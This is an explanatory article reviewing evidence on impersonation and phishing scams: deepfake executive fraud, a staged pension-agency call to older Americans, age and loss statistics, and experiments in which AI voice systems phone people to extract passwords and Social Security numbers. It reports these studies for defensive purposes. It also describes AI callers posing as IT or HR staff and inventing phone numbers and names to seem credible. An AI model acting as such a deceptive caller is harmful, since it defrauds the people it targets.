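Many firms rely on a second person's approval, with mixed results. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men, who have not been tried, over a $129 million fraud on companies around the world. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* draws on the indictment, which alleges that callers used AI to imitate chief executives and then passed employees on to a fake lawyer. The group sought about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank, where an employee authorised a wire but the back office stopped it. The indictment doesn't explain why the back office did so. A month later, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million to the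 same method.

Two other cases show how a second person can fail to stop a scam. On 9 April 2026 the chief executive of a Singapore-based company took a WhatsApp call from a scammer posing as the group's chairman. He told his CFO to arrange the money for an acquisition, and US$36.3 million left the company within days. Mothership's report doesn't mention AI. At Fideuram, part of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, the chairman believed a fake request and told his finance department to make a series of transfers abroad, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). The transfers came to about €95 million and followed a WhatsApp message in the name of Intesa's chief executive and a call in the cloned voice of a well-known lawyer. In September, il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) put the missing sum at €36 million.

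Both companies had more than one person handling the payment. But the second person received a real order from a real superior, so nothing about it looked fake to them. A second approver adds protection only if their job is to trace the order to its origin and they can refuse a boss who hasn't done so.

Limits and delays help when everything else has failed. Arup's payments averaged about HK$13 million, and a cap on the weekly total to new accounts would have interrupted them early. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a finance director who, in March 2025, signed a non-disclosure agreement for a fake lawyer, joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of his chief executive and sent US$499,000. When the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million the next day, he realised it was a scam and alerted the bank. The police in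 Singapore and Hong Kong froze all of the money he had sent within two days of the transfer. In the chairman case, nobody discovered the fraud until 17 April, four days after the first payment, and roughly US$15 million was still missing a month later.

Scammers use secrecy to get people to skip all of this. The Arup message concerned a secret transaction, and the Singapore director had signed a promise not to talk. According to Brinsa, one defendant had a handwritten script for the lawyer's calls. If an employee asked whether any colleague had signed too, the scripted answer was that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. After that, asking a colleague feels like going behind the boss's back. A company can remove that pressure by ruling in advance that no payment is too confidential for a call-back. Brinsa adds that the company must then support an employee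 who holds a payment, even when the caller really is the boss.

None of this evidence comes from a controlled test, and frauds that a routine check stops on the first day rarely reach the newspapers, so nobody can say how often such checks work. The checks also delay honest payments, including the occasional real acquisition that is both urgent and secret. For most payments, the delay costs little. At 5% interest, holding one of Arup's HK$13 million transfers for a day would have cost about HK$1,800.

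## A staged impostor call to 644 older Americans

A company can require its staff to call back before they pay anyone, but retired people answering their own phones have no such rule. Most of what researchers know about how they respond to scams comes from surveys and complaints, which miss many victims. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* by running a fake scam.

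The 644 participants belonged to the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study in the Chicago area whose members agree to a clinical and cognitive examination every year. Most members live in retirement communities, retirement homes or subsidised housing. The participants were 85.6 years old on average, and the oldest was nearly 105. About 78% were women and 92% were White. They averaged 16 years of education, and 82 of them had dementia.

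### The invented agency

The researchers invented a government body called the US Retirement Protection Task Force, which supposedly kept files that people need for Social Security and Medicare, the American state pension and health insurance for older people. In October and November 2021 they sent everyone two letters about a possible account breach, asking them to confirm their details by ringing a free number or logging in to a website. They emailed the same message to the 223 people with a working email address. A live caller also tried to phone each person twice, to mention suspicious activity on the account and ask whether a requested change was genuine.

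The caller was human and didn't pretend to be anyone the participants knew, so the experiment tested the influence of an official title and official-looking letters. An AI caller posing as a civil servant would rely on the same cues.

Participants had not agreed to this particular test, because telling them about it would have invalidated the results. A review board approved the deception, and the researchers planned to explain it to participants afterwards and arrange a talk about fraud. The pandemic disrupted that plan, and the researchers were still explaining the deception to participants when the paper appeared almost two years later.

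### Half of those who spoke to the caller went along

| Response | People | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 who spoke to the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answered nor rang in | 441 | 68.5% | |
| Spoke, but with doubts, and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Spoke without scepticism, or gave information | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

The headline figure of 16.4% is low mainly because the caller reached fewer than a third of the participants. A real scammer can keep ringing. If the people who never picked up would have behaved like those who did, about half of the whole group would have gone along. Nobody can know whether they would have, and some presumably ignore unknown callers on purpose.

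The label "no engagement" also refers only to engagement by phone. The researchers counted 246 visits to the fake agency's website but could identify only 20 of the visitors, so some people in the top row may have gone online instead. Email drew much less engagement, with 143 people opening the message and 8 clicking the link.

The bottom row covers a wide range of behaviour. Yu and colleagues counted people as sceptical if they refused to cooperate, give information or be recorded, or if they questioned the caller's intentions or asked what the agency was. Anyone who did none of these things counted as having gone along, as did anyone who confirmed that they hadn't changed their account, name or address. Nearly three-quarters of the 106 gave some personal information. Roughly 30 people, close to 5% of all participants and about one in seven of those who spoke to the caller, gave the last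 four digits of their Social Security number, which American institutions often use to check identity.

Yu and colleagues contrast these results with earlier surveys, which suggest that about one in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment falls victim to fraud each year. Those surveys count people who say they were defrauded, whereas somebody who tells a stranger "no, I didn't change my address" hasn't lost anything yet. But the caller in the study applied little pressure, and the agency didn't exist. Yu and colleagues expect criminals to succeed more often, because they push much harder and use the names of real agencies.

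### What set those people apart

Low scam awareness was the trait most clearly associated with a higher chance of being deceived. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean less awareness, people who went along averaged 2.55, compared with 2.25 for the sceptics and 2.17 for those who never spoke to the caller. People who went along also answered fewer financial literacy questions correctly, at 72.8% compared with 80.0% for the sceptics.

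These differences are too small to identify the people at risk. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who went along would have lower awareness than a randomly chosen sceptic about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for financial literacy is similar, at 62%. Yu and colleagues compared the groups on 20 characteristics, so chance alone would probably produce one apparent difference. Only the difference in awareness remains significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

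Yu and colleagues name cognition as a third factor, but the average cognition scores give little support for it. The only reliable gap was between the sceptics, who scored highest, and the people who never spoke to the caller. Dementia was more clearly linked to going along. Among people who spoke to the caller, 15 of the 19 with dementia went along, compared with 91 of the 184 without it. Across the whole sample the rates were similar, at 18% with dementia and 16% without, because people with dementia seldom came to the phone. Still, 91 of the 106 people who went along did not have dementia, so protecting only people with a diagnosis would miss most of them.

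When Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia, the people who went along with the call still had lower scam awareness. The differences in financial literacy and cognition were in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant.

Many of the traits that people associate with fraud victims made no detectable difference. Those who went along were about the same age as the sceptics (86.2 years on average, against 85.8) and were not measurably lonelier, more depressed or more trusting. Income and education had no detectable effect either, but the group was well educated and mostly White, so the experiment was a weak test of both.

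Fewer of the people who went along said they had been defrauded before, 6.7% compared with 12.6% of the sceptics. That gap could also be chance. If it is real, perhaps past victims had learned to be careful, or people who go along with impostors are less likely to realise afterwards that they were defrauded. In the second case, surveys of past fraud would be least reliable for the people most likely to fall for it.

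### Which came first

The experiment was cross-sectional, meaning the researchers compared people at one point in time instead of following them over time, so it can show that low awareness and going along with the caller occur together, but not that one causes the other.

The awareness questionnaire also seems to measure habits as much as knowledge. It appears to be the same five-statement scale that Rush researchers use to measure susceptibility to scams. Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) also used the scale in *Spot the Scam*, and they report that one statement is about answering the phone whenever it rings, even without knowing who is calling. A person could know all about scams and still agree with that. If the score reflects a lifelong habit of being polite to callers, a leaflet about fraud probably won't change it.

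A more worrying explanation is that some people score badly because they have an undiagnosed illness. Patricia Boyle, who also worked on the staged call, led a 2019 study that linked low scam awareness with later dementia. If low awareness is partly a symptom of early changes in the brain, the people who most need a lesson are also the least able to remember it. A safeguard that someone else sets up, such as a bank's limit on transfers to new accounts, would suit them better.

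Following people over time can at least establish which change comes first. *Aging in America* (Mottola, Yu and Boyle, 2024), a preliminary conference paper, describes such work on the same Chicago project. Knowledge of money and health matters declined in 83.5% of participants. Those whose knowledge declined faster were later more susceptible to scams, whatever level they had started from. This supports the idea that losing knowledge leaves people exposed. But that work measured susceptibility by a score on the five statements, not by what people did on a call.

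People blame loneliness more than these studies justify. Mottola and colleagues report that it was associated with poor financial and health decisions only among people with low cognition. Alberts and colleagues had expected lonely people to be worse at judging scam emails, but loneliness scores didn't help predict who judged them correctly. These tests offered lonely people little, though. A single call about a pension file provides no company, while a scammer posing as a sweetheart provides a great deal. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $584 million to romance and similar confidence scams in 2025, according to the FBI, which was 63% of the reported losses across all ages.

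### Larger losses, not more victims

Everyone whom Yu and colleagues called was old, so their experiment can't show whether older people are easier to fool than younger ones. Many people assume so because older people lose the most money. The FBI's figures for online crime in 2025 look like this:

| Age | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 people | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
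| 20–29 | 112,069 | 2.5 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | 3.3 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | 4.0 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | 3.0 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | 2.5 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The rates per 1,000 people use rough census estimates of each group's size, and more than a fifth of complainants gave no age. With those cautions, the over-60s stand out largely because the FBI puts about 82 million people in one band, twice as many as in any other. Per head, they complained less often than people in their thirties, forties or fifties, and lost about $94, compared with about $90 for people in their fifties. The average loss per complaint rises steadily with age.

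According to the FBI, complaints from people aged 60 and over rose by 37% in 2025, and their losses rose by 59%. *New FBI Report* (2026), from AARP, an American membership organisation for people over 50, also puts the rise in losses at about 60%. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts it at 37%, which is evidently the figure for complaints. Investment fraud caused most of the increase, with older people's losses to it rising from $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Their losses to government impersonation, the kind of scam that the Chicago team imitated, roughly doubled to $413 million, just over half of the total for all ages.

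The same pattern holds for complaints that mention AI. People aged 60 and over filed only 14% of them, but lost an average of about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else.

Data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects reports of consumer fraud, separate the two questions more directly. In 2024, older adults who contacted the agency were less likely than younger ones to say they had lost money. Those who did lose money lost more than younger adults, and the median loss for people aged 80 and over was above $1,600. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, more willing to report a scam that failed, or both.

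Older Americans reported about $3 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2025. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 70% of that came from the 6% of older victims who lost at least $100,000. Those 6,769 people lost an average of roughly $310,000 each, so the total is a poor guide to what the typical older person who answers the phone loses.

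### Why the surveys disagree

Wealth explains much of the gap in dollar losses between older and younger victims, since older people tend to have more savings to steal. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, notes that baby boomers, now aged about 62 to 80, hold about 51% of America's wealth. People aged 60 and over suffered about 46% of the losses in FBI data where the victim's age is known, so their share of the losses is no larger than their share of the wealth. The comparison is rough because much of that wealth is in houses, which are harder to steal by telephone. Wealth also explains only why older people lose more money when they are fooled, not how often they are fooled.

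Estimating how many people get fooled requires asking people who never complained to an agency. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults, and about 6% said they had personally lost money to a scammer in 2025. The rate was similar at every age, but it was higher among people with lower incomes and those without a bachelor's degree (7%, compared with 4% of those with one). Malek Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports rates of 9% for Hispanic adults, 8% for Black adults and 5% for White adults. Gallup cautions that none of these characteristics is much use for predicting who will become a victim.

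Only about 300 people in the sample were personal victims, so Gallup could have missed a modest difference between age groups, such as 5% against 7%, but a large one would have shown up.

Gallup's results also suggest how complaint data might exaggerate the role of age. Victims reported about 3% of scams that cost less than $125 to the FTC or another federal agency, 11% of those that cost $125 to $1,999, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Suppose 1,000 young victims lose $100 each and 1,000 older victims lose $3,000 each. At those rates, about 30 of the young victims and 200 of the older ones would appear in the federal files, although scammers had fooled both groups equally often. The real gap in typical losses is narrower, so the distortion is smaller, but it works in the same direction. Alberts and colleagues cite a median loss in 2022 of $1,000 for people aged 70 and over and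 $550 for young adults.

AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* reports a survey of 1,696 adults in which 41% of people aged 50 and over had been victims, compared with 35% of those aged 18 to 49. Much of the disagreement with Gallup comes from two differences in the question. AARP counted people whose personal information a criminal had misused, even if nobody had tricked them, so a stolen card number would qualify. Gallup told people to leave such cases out unless someone had deceived them. AARP also set no time limit, whereas Gallup's 6% covers a single year.

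AARP's question had no time limit, so older people had more years in which to become victims. The average person in the younger group has been an adult for about 16 years, and the average person in the older group for perhaps 47. If the yearly risk had always been the same for everybody, 35% in the younger group would imply roughly 70% in the older one, but AARP found 41%. That shortfall doesn't prove that older people are harder to fool, because the yearly risk was surely lower before the internet, people forget old losses, and the same people get caught more than once. Still, the older group's rate was only six points higher after three extra decades, which is no evidence that older people are easier to fool.

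Age groups differ in the kinds of scams they are exposed to, as well as in how long they are exposed. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, shows that adults under 60 are much more likely than older adults to report losing money to fake online shops, fake jobs and investment schemes. Older victims in the FTC data more often report scams involving technical support, prizes, romance or people posing as government officials. AARP found that 25% of younger adults answer calls from strangers at least half the time, compared with 16% of those aged 50 and over. If scammers phoned everyone equally often, older adults would be caught less often because they answer fewer calls from strangers.

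### The same emails for young and old

An experiment that gives everyone the same material can separate how easily people are fooled from how often scammers contact them, which surveys can't do. Alberts and colleagues showed 48 emails, half of them scams, to 106 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 108 people aged 54 to 81 recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants labelled each email as a scam or genuine.

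The older group recognised 73% of the scams and wrongly called 45% of the genuine emails scams, compared with 74% and 40% for the students. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.7 for the older group and 0.9 for the students. Alberts and colleagues calculated d′ for each person and found no reliable difference between the age groups, with the data favouring "no difference" by about seven to one. Response bias didn't differ reliably either. A separate analysis did find the students slightly more accurate overall, at 67% against 64%, because they doubted fewer genuine emails. A brief lesson halfway through made both groups more likely to say "scam" but no better at telling the emails apart.

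The older participants rated their confidence at 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for the students. This could matter outside the laboratory, since people who feel sure have little reason to ask a relative for a second opinion. Mottola and colleagues found that older people who overestimated or underestimated their own memory made poorer financial decisions.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In June 2020, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues showed five pandemic-themed offers to 210 adults (*Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, 2021). Participants aged 65 to 84 were as willing to act on the offers as younger participants, but thought them less beneficial.

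Both experiments recruited their older participants on Prolific, so they tested people comfortable enough online to do paid studies there. Only about a third of the Chicago participants had an email address the researchers could use. People in their late eighties may well face risks that a healthy 70-year-old at a computer doesn't face yet. That could be one reason for the lack of consensus in research that Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) describe in *Age differences in trust and fraud*. They cite work on older people living at home in which susceptibility did rise with age.

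Trust is the usual explanation for why it might. Alberts and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Castle and colleagues and a newer one of their own in which older adults were more likely than young ones to rate a face as trustworthy. The Chicago experiment found no difference in trust between those who went along and the sceptics, but if old age makes nearly everyone a little more trusting, a comparison among old people would miss it. Rating a photograph as trustworthy is also very different from giving a caller part of a Social Security number.

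The evidence on age is even weaker for synthetic speech. The 2026 listening game showed no age trend, but most of its players were under 50.

### Refusing without spotting a fake

Being able to recognise synthetic speech would not have helped on the Chicago call, because the caller was human. The sceptics protected themselves by asking what the agency was or by declining to answer. But a real pension office will sometimes struggle to help someone who always declines to answer.

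The request was awkward to refuse because the caller asked whether a change to the account was legitimate, and anyone who cares about their savings would naturally say they never asked for one. Some people who went along may have thought they were stopping a thief. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) describes criminals who use the same trick, sending fake security alerts to exploit older people's vigilance about their money. Reports from older adults who lost at least $10,000 to impostors of this kind rose more than fourfold between 2020 and 2024. Advice to watch for suspicious activity can therefore help the scammer, unless it also tells people which number to call.

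Seventeen participants called the agency themselves, and 12 of them went along with the person who answered, compared with 94 of the 186 who only picked up when the caller rang. Calling the agency may have felt like checking, as the video meeting did to the Arup worker. It resembles the standard advice to hang up and call back, but these participants used the number printed in the agency's own letters.

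## Automated scam calls tested against graded warnings

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had an AI system call and talk with 240 people, after giving them anything from no warning to a very pointed one. In the Chicago experiment, the voice was human and nobody had warned the participants.

### Three calls to an invented company

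The participants came from Prolific and were 37 years old on average. Each played a secretary at a made-up firm called Innovatech Solutions and had a page of company information to refer to. Some of it was public, such as the address, opening hours and annual revenue. The secret information was colleagues' direct phone numbers and the secretary's own password and Social Security number.

Each participant then took three calls in random order, all from the AI. In the two harmless calls, a courier needed details to deliver a parcel, and a company interested in a partnership asked for public financial information. In the other call, the AI tried to get confidential information. For a third of participants, it posed as the head of a partner firm who urgently needed the chief executive's direct number. For the others, it posed as either IT support, asking for the password to complete a security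 update, or the personnel department, asking for the Social Security number to update its records. Participants knew they were in a study, but not that the callers were AI or that one of them was dishonest.

The researchers ran four groups of 60 people, adding to the instructions each time.

| Instructions | Gave the secret away | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 | 77% | 65–86% |
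| Also: don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% | 46–70% |
| Also: examples of confidential information, such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 | 38% | 27–51% |
| Also: a video explaining that phone scammers had already attacked the firm | 20 of 60 | 33% | 23–46% |

Overall, 124 people (52%) gave the secret away. The rate was 43 percentage points lower in the most strongly warned group than in the unwarned group, a 57% reduction. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be anywhere from 26 to 57 points, but it is clearly not due to chance. The difference between the two most strongly warned groups, 23 people versus 20, could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that hearing about earlier attacks gave any extra protection.

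The biggest single change concerned the chief executive's phone number. Of the 20 unwarned people whom the caller asked for it, 18 gave it. The general warning about confidential information barely mattered, with 17 of 20 still giving it. Once the instructions named direct phone numbers as confidential, only 8 of 20 did. Passwords followed a different pattern, falling from 14 to 8 with the general warning alone. Most people presumably know that a password is secret and need only a reminder, whereas a phone number doesn't look like a secret until somebody says that it is. (Twenty people per cell is few, so this is a likely reading, not a firm result.)

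### Refusing and putting off

Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 61 refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off by saying they weren't authorised, offering to pass the call to a colleague, or asking the caller to email the company's general address. The rest gave false information or ran into technical faults.

The general warning hardly changed refusals, which went from 6 to 5, but the number of people who put the caller off rose from 6 to 16. Refusals jumped to 25 when the instructions listed what was confidential, and stayed there in the last group. The list seems to let people say no when they would otherwise look for a polite way out.

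Putting a caller off is close to what procedural training teaches, and these participants did it even though the warnings told them what to protect, not how to check a caller. Putting the caller off doesn't always end the danger. In one call, a participant declined to read out her Social Security number but then accepted the caller's offer to send instructions for a "secure" way of supplying it. The researchers counted this as a failed attack, but a real criminal would have sent the instructions.

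### A job title and a fluent conversation

The callers used stock voices that did not imitate anyone the participants knew. They relied on a plausible role and their ability to hold a conversation.

Before the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 46% of participants rated them mostly or highly credible, 32% rated them less than credible, and the rest were neutral. The 68% that Figueiredo and colleagues emphasise includes the neutral answers. After the reveal, 63% said the experience had been at least as good as an ordinary phone conversation, and 71% thought the AI had handled their questions well. More than half had noticed at least occasional delays.

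Yet 82% also said they had suspected an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. That is probably too high, since people often believe they saw something coming once they have been told about it. If the answers are accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who gave away a secret had suspected an AI early, since only 43 of all 240 said they began to suspect later or not at all. The question covered all three calls together, so some may have become suspicious only after giving away a secret.

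Many of these participants kept talking to a caller who sounded synthetic to them, which can be reasonable because honest companies use automated callers too. A course in recognising synthetic speech would have taught them something they already thought they knew.

Ratings of how real the voice sounded had a correlation of about 0.20 with whether the attack succeeded, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. Even that correlation may exist because success raised the ratings, since people who have just learned that a machine fooled them have a motive to call it lifelike. Ratings of the caller's credibility were also higher among people who disclosed information, but these ratings have a milder form of the same problem, because people who have handed over a password would rather believe that the caller was credible.

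Participants probably shared information largely because the role supplied a reason for the request. An IT department deals with passwords, and a personnel department keeps Social Security numbers. About 35% of participants said they had felt "somewhat obliged or interested" when deciding what to share. One participant who had given out the chief executive's number wrote that the IT company where they really worked never does so, and added, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing."

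The AI caller's fluency helped it in some conversations but exposed it in others. When one participant asked for a phone number, apparently to verify the call, the AI invented one. Anyone who took that number as proof would have made the same mistake as the Chicago participants who called the number in the fake agency's letters. Another participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name. The AI made up a name and a history of meetings, and the participant ended the call. This question, like the Ferrari executive's question about a book, had a definite answer that the caller didn't know.

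Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded slightly less often, and suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice something wrong. That may be true, but the AI hung up once the scam succeeded, so successful calls tended to be short regardless of what the participant noticed.

### What warnings cost honest callers

A warning that made people refuse every request would protect the company's secrets but make it impossible to deal with. The two harmless calls could have shown how often the warnings made people refuse reasonable requests, but the researchers describe the results without counting them. Many participants readily gave the courier the address and opening hours. In the partnership call, participants in the early groups shared figures such as annual revenue, while some in the later groups said they weren't authorised or referred the caller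 to somebody else. The warnings therefore led some participants to withhold information that nobody had called confidential.

The missing number would help show whether the warnings made people better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more suspicious of everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that unwarned participants turned away 5% of harmless callers. If the warnings had only made people more suspicious, leaving their ability to tell the two apart (d′) unchanged, the most strongly warned group would have turned away about 31% of harmless callers. A share well below that would mean the warnings had improved that ability. "Some" is consistent with either result.

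Turning away even a small share of honest callers would affect many people, since most callers are honest. If a reception desk takes 1,000 calls a month and one is an attack like these, the strongest warning would prevent a disclosure in a little under half of all months. If the warning also led staff to turn away 2% of honest callers, about 20 people a month would go without an answer, or about 46 for each disclosure prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the warning protects a password and the honest callers only wanted the opening hours.

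How much a rule inconveniences honest callers depends on how it is written. They almost never need an employee's password, so protecting passwords will annoy hardly anyone. Protecting direct phone numbers is harder, because the real head of a partner firm might have a good reason to want one. Taking a message solves most of that problem. It delays the honest caller by an hour or so, and an impostor gets nothing unless the return call goes to a number he supplied.

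Caution about public information may also be worthwhile. Innovatech's "public" details included its bank and account number, and one participant felt odd about giving that out. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that scammers collect such facts to prepare later attacks, and a caller who knows the right bank sounds like an insider.

### What people do with a secret that isn't theirs

The participants were paid to play a helpful secretary at a fictional company, and giving away its password had no real consequences for them. This probably raised the disclosure rates in every group.

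The Chicago call gives a rough idea of how much role-play may have raised compliance. Its participants hadn't been warned either, and about one in seven of those who spoke to the caller gave the last four digits of their real Social Security number. In the unwarned role-playing group, 14 of the 20 people who were asked for an invented number gave all of it. The two groups differed greatly in age and the callers told different stories, so we can't attribute the whole gap to role-play. Still, 77% is a poor guide to how often an AI caller would succeed with real employees.

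Other features of the study could have lowered the rates. Participants knew they were in an experiment and had agreed in advance to studies that might deceive them, whereas people at work have neither hint.

Comparisons between the groups are more reliable than the rates themselves if role-play inflated each group's rate by a similar amount. But the researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so later participants may have differed from earlier ones. Showing people a video about phone scammers minutes before the call also comes close to telling them what the experiment is about. Some of the drop may therefore reflect people working out the right answer, which they would do less well in everyday life.

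The sample was also selective. Of the 1,099 people who opened the study, 781 withdrew, many of them apparently because they had only reserved a place. Others may have been too cautious to give researchers their phone number. Only two of the 240 were over 65, so the finding of no significant age difference doesn't extend to the people in the Chicago study.

The role-play also left out the most important check, which is calling back to verify the request. Participants had a direct number for Innovatech's IT manager, and a real secretary could have called it to ask about the security update, but in the role-play there was nobody to answer. The experiment therefore shows what people do when told to guard a secret, but it can't show whether they would follow a call-back rule.

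*A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers* comes closer to ordinary conditions. Human callers tried 27 scripts on 186 university participants, who all knew to expect a scam call within the next three months. A large fraction still fell for it. Because everyone was warned, the study can't show how many people the warning protected, but it suggests that expecting a scam call protects people much less than knowing which request to refuse.

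### Recorded messages to 3,000 real phones

An older field experiment used no role-play. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) called the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff, none of whom knew about the study, during one week in March 2017. A recorded message gave a reason to act, asked the listener to press 1, and then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded that a key was pressed, but not which one.

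Most calls went to voicemail. Of the 256 people who pressed 1, 148 (58%) went on to enter something, or 4.9% of everyone on the list. The researchers then revealed the deception and asked whether the scam had been convincing. Thirty-five said yes, 37 said no and the other 76 didn't answer.

Some of those 37 may have complied despite being suspicious, like the participant who gave out the chief executive's number against their own employer's practice. But a few said they had typed false digits, which is a way of resisting the scam. Others had just been told they'd fallen for a trick and may not have wanted to admit it. Tu and colleagues left all 37 out and counted the remaining 111 as "possibly tricked".

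The caller's claimed role made the clearest difference. Messages from a fictitious university payroll office, the "W-2 Administration", possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, compared with 3 of 600 for messages in the name of the tax authority, the IRS. That thirteenfold gap is partly due to the phone numbers shown, which were local for the payroll calls and from Washington for the tax calls. In the one group that heard the tax message from a local number, 6 of 300 people were possibly tricked, compared with 21 of 300 for a payroll message in the same synthetic voice. In this fairer comparison, impersonating an office inside the organisation was still about three and a half times as effective.

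Familiar details made the call more convincing too. Two people said they trusted it because it came to their work phone, and three wrongly believed the number was the university's. When the display also showed the name "W-2 Administration", the count rose from 21 to 31 of 300, but that difference could be chance.

Nearly everyone who explained why the tax call had failed to convince them said that the IRS doesn't ring people like that, or that they already knew about such scams. The IRS had been warning the public for years. No one had warned them about a payroll office, and two people doubted that call only because a real one would have asked for the whole number. This fits the Innovatech result. A warning seems to protect people against the request or the caller that it names, and much less against the next one. (Later experiments have tested public warnings directly.)

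A recorded human voice possibly tricked 6 of 300 people, and a synthetic one 2 of 300. With so few successes, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between them.

### Newer voices

The language model behind the Innovatech calls dates from late 2023, and participants complained of delays, interruptions and an overly measured way of speaking. Systems released since then have fewer of these faults. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer voice systems with human callers. In the study, 4,100 American adults heard a recorded scam call or read its transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller wanted.

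Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants would or might have complied. The figure reached 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress. Both figures include "might", so the share who would definitely have complied is lower. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than any other factor measured, and participants found the best AI voice, from the company Sesame, about as persuasive as a human one.

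Participants were poor at telling AI voices from human ones. They correctly labelled about 70% of the AI voices, but recognised only 24% to 46% of the human callers as human, depending on the scam. That gives a d′ between about −0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is chance, and shows a strong bias towards answering "AI". Frequent AI users did no better. Heiding and colleagues recommend teaching the public to recognise manipulation rather than synthetic speech.

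These figures can't be compared directly with the Innovatech ones because nobody in the 2026 study spoke to the caller. Deciding what one would do after hearing a recording differs from having to answer a caller's question. The clips that Bhatti and colleagues used contained only the opening of each call, without any request, so they can't show whether people who mistook a synthetic voice for a human one would have done what it asked.

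A later addition to the Innovatech experiment gives a rough idea of how well a flawless voice would do. The researchers hired a professional ethical hacker, who makes such calls to test companies' security, to ask 20 strongly warned participants for the Social Security number. The hacker got it from 10 of them, and the AI had got it from 8 of 20. The difference wasn't significant, but groups of 20 are too small to show that the two are equally effective. The AI's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 percentage points below the hacker's to 19 points above it.

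If AI callers are only about as good as human ones, their main advantage is price. Heiding and colleagues estimate that scam calls made by people would lose money at American wages, while AI calls appear to pay for themselves with several of the systems tested. In the Innovatech experiment, an attack cost about 39 cents in service charges, and the strongest warning raised the cost of each success from 50 cents to $1.16. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that such increases might deter criminals, but a working password would still cost less than $8 in service charges if only one call in twenty succeeded.

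## Phishing training tested on hospital and company staff

The Innovatech participants heard their warning minutes before the call. Employers have to teach their staff weeks or months ahead, and most of the evidence on how well that works comes from email. In simulated phishing, a company sends its own staff fake scam emails, records who clicks, and shows those people a short lesson about what they missed. Security firms call this embedded training, and it is based on the theory that people learn best right after a mistake.

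### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

The most detailed test of that theory, presented in 2025, comes from Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They analysed 19,789 employees of a large Californian hospital system, from doctors to accountants, between January and October 2023. Each person received one fake email in each of eight months and "failed" by clicking the link. The hospital system randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups of about 3,950, which determined what they saw after a click:

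- an error page that didn't mention phishing (the control group)
- a page of general tips
- a general question-and-answer exercise
- a page that marked the warning signs in the email the person had just clicked
- a question-and-answer exercise about that same email

The hospital's training probably reduced clicking, but not by much. Across the ten emails the hospital used, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the four training groups, a gap of 1.7 points before rounding. The four lessons had similar results, with averages between 11.9% and 12.2%. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that being in a training group cut the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 14%. Applied to the control group's 13.8%, that would be a drop of about 1.1 points.

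The choice of email mattered far more:

| Fake email | Control group | Range of the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| Change to dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |

Hardly any staff fell for emails about suspended accounts, which are among the oldest phishing tricks. But nearly a third clicked on a routine notice about holidays, whether or not they were in a training group.

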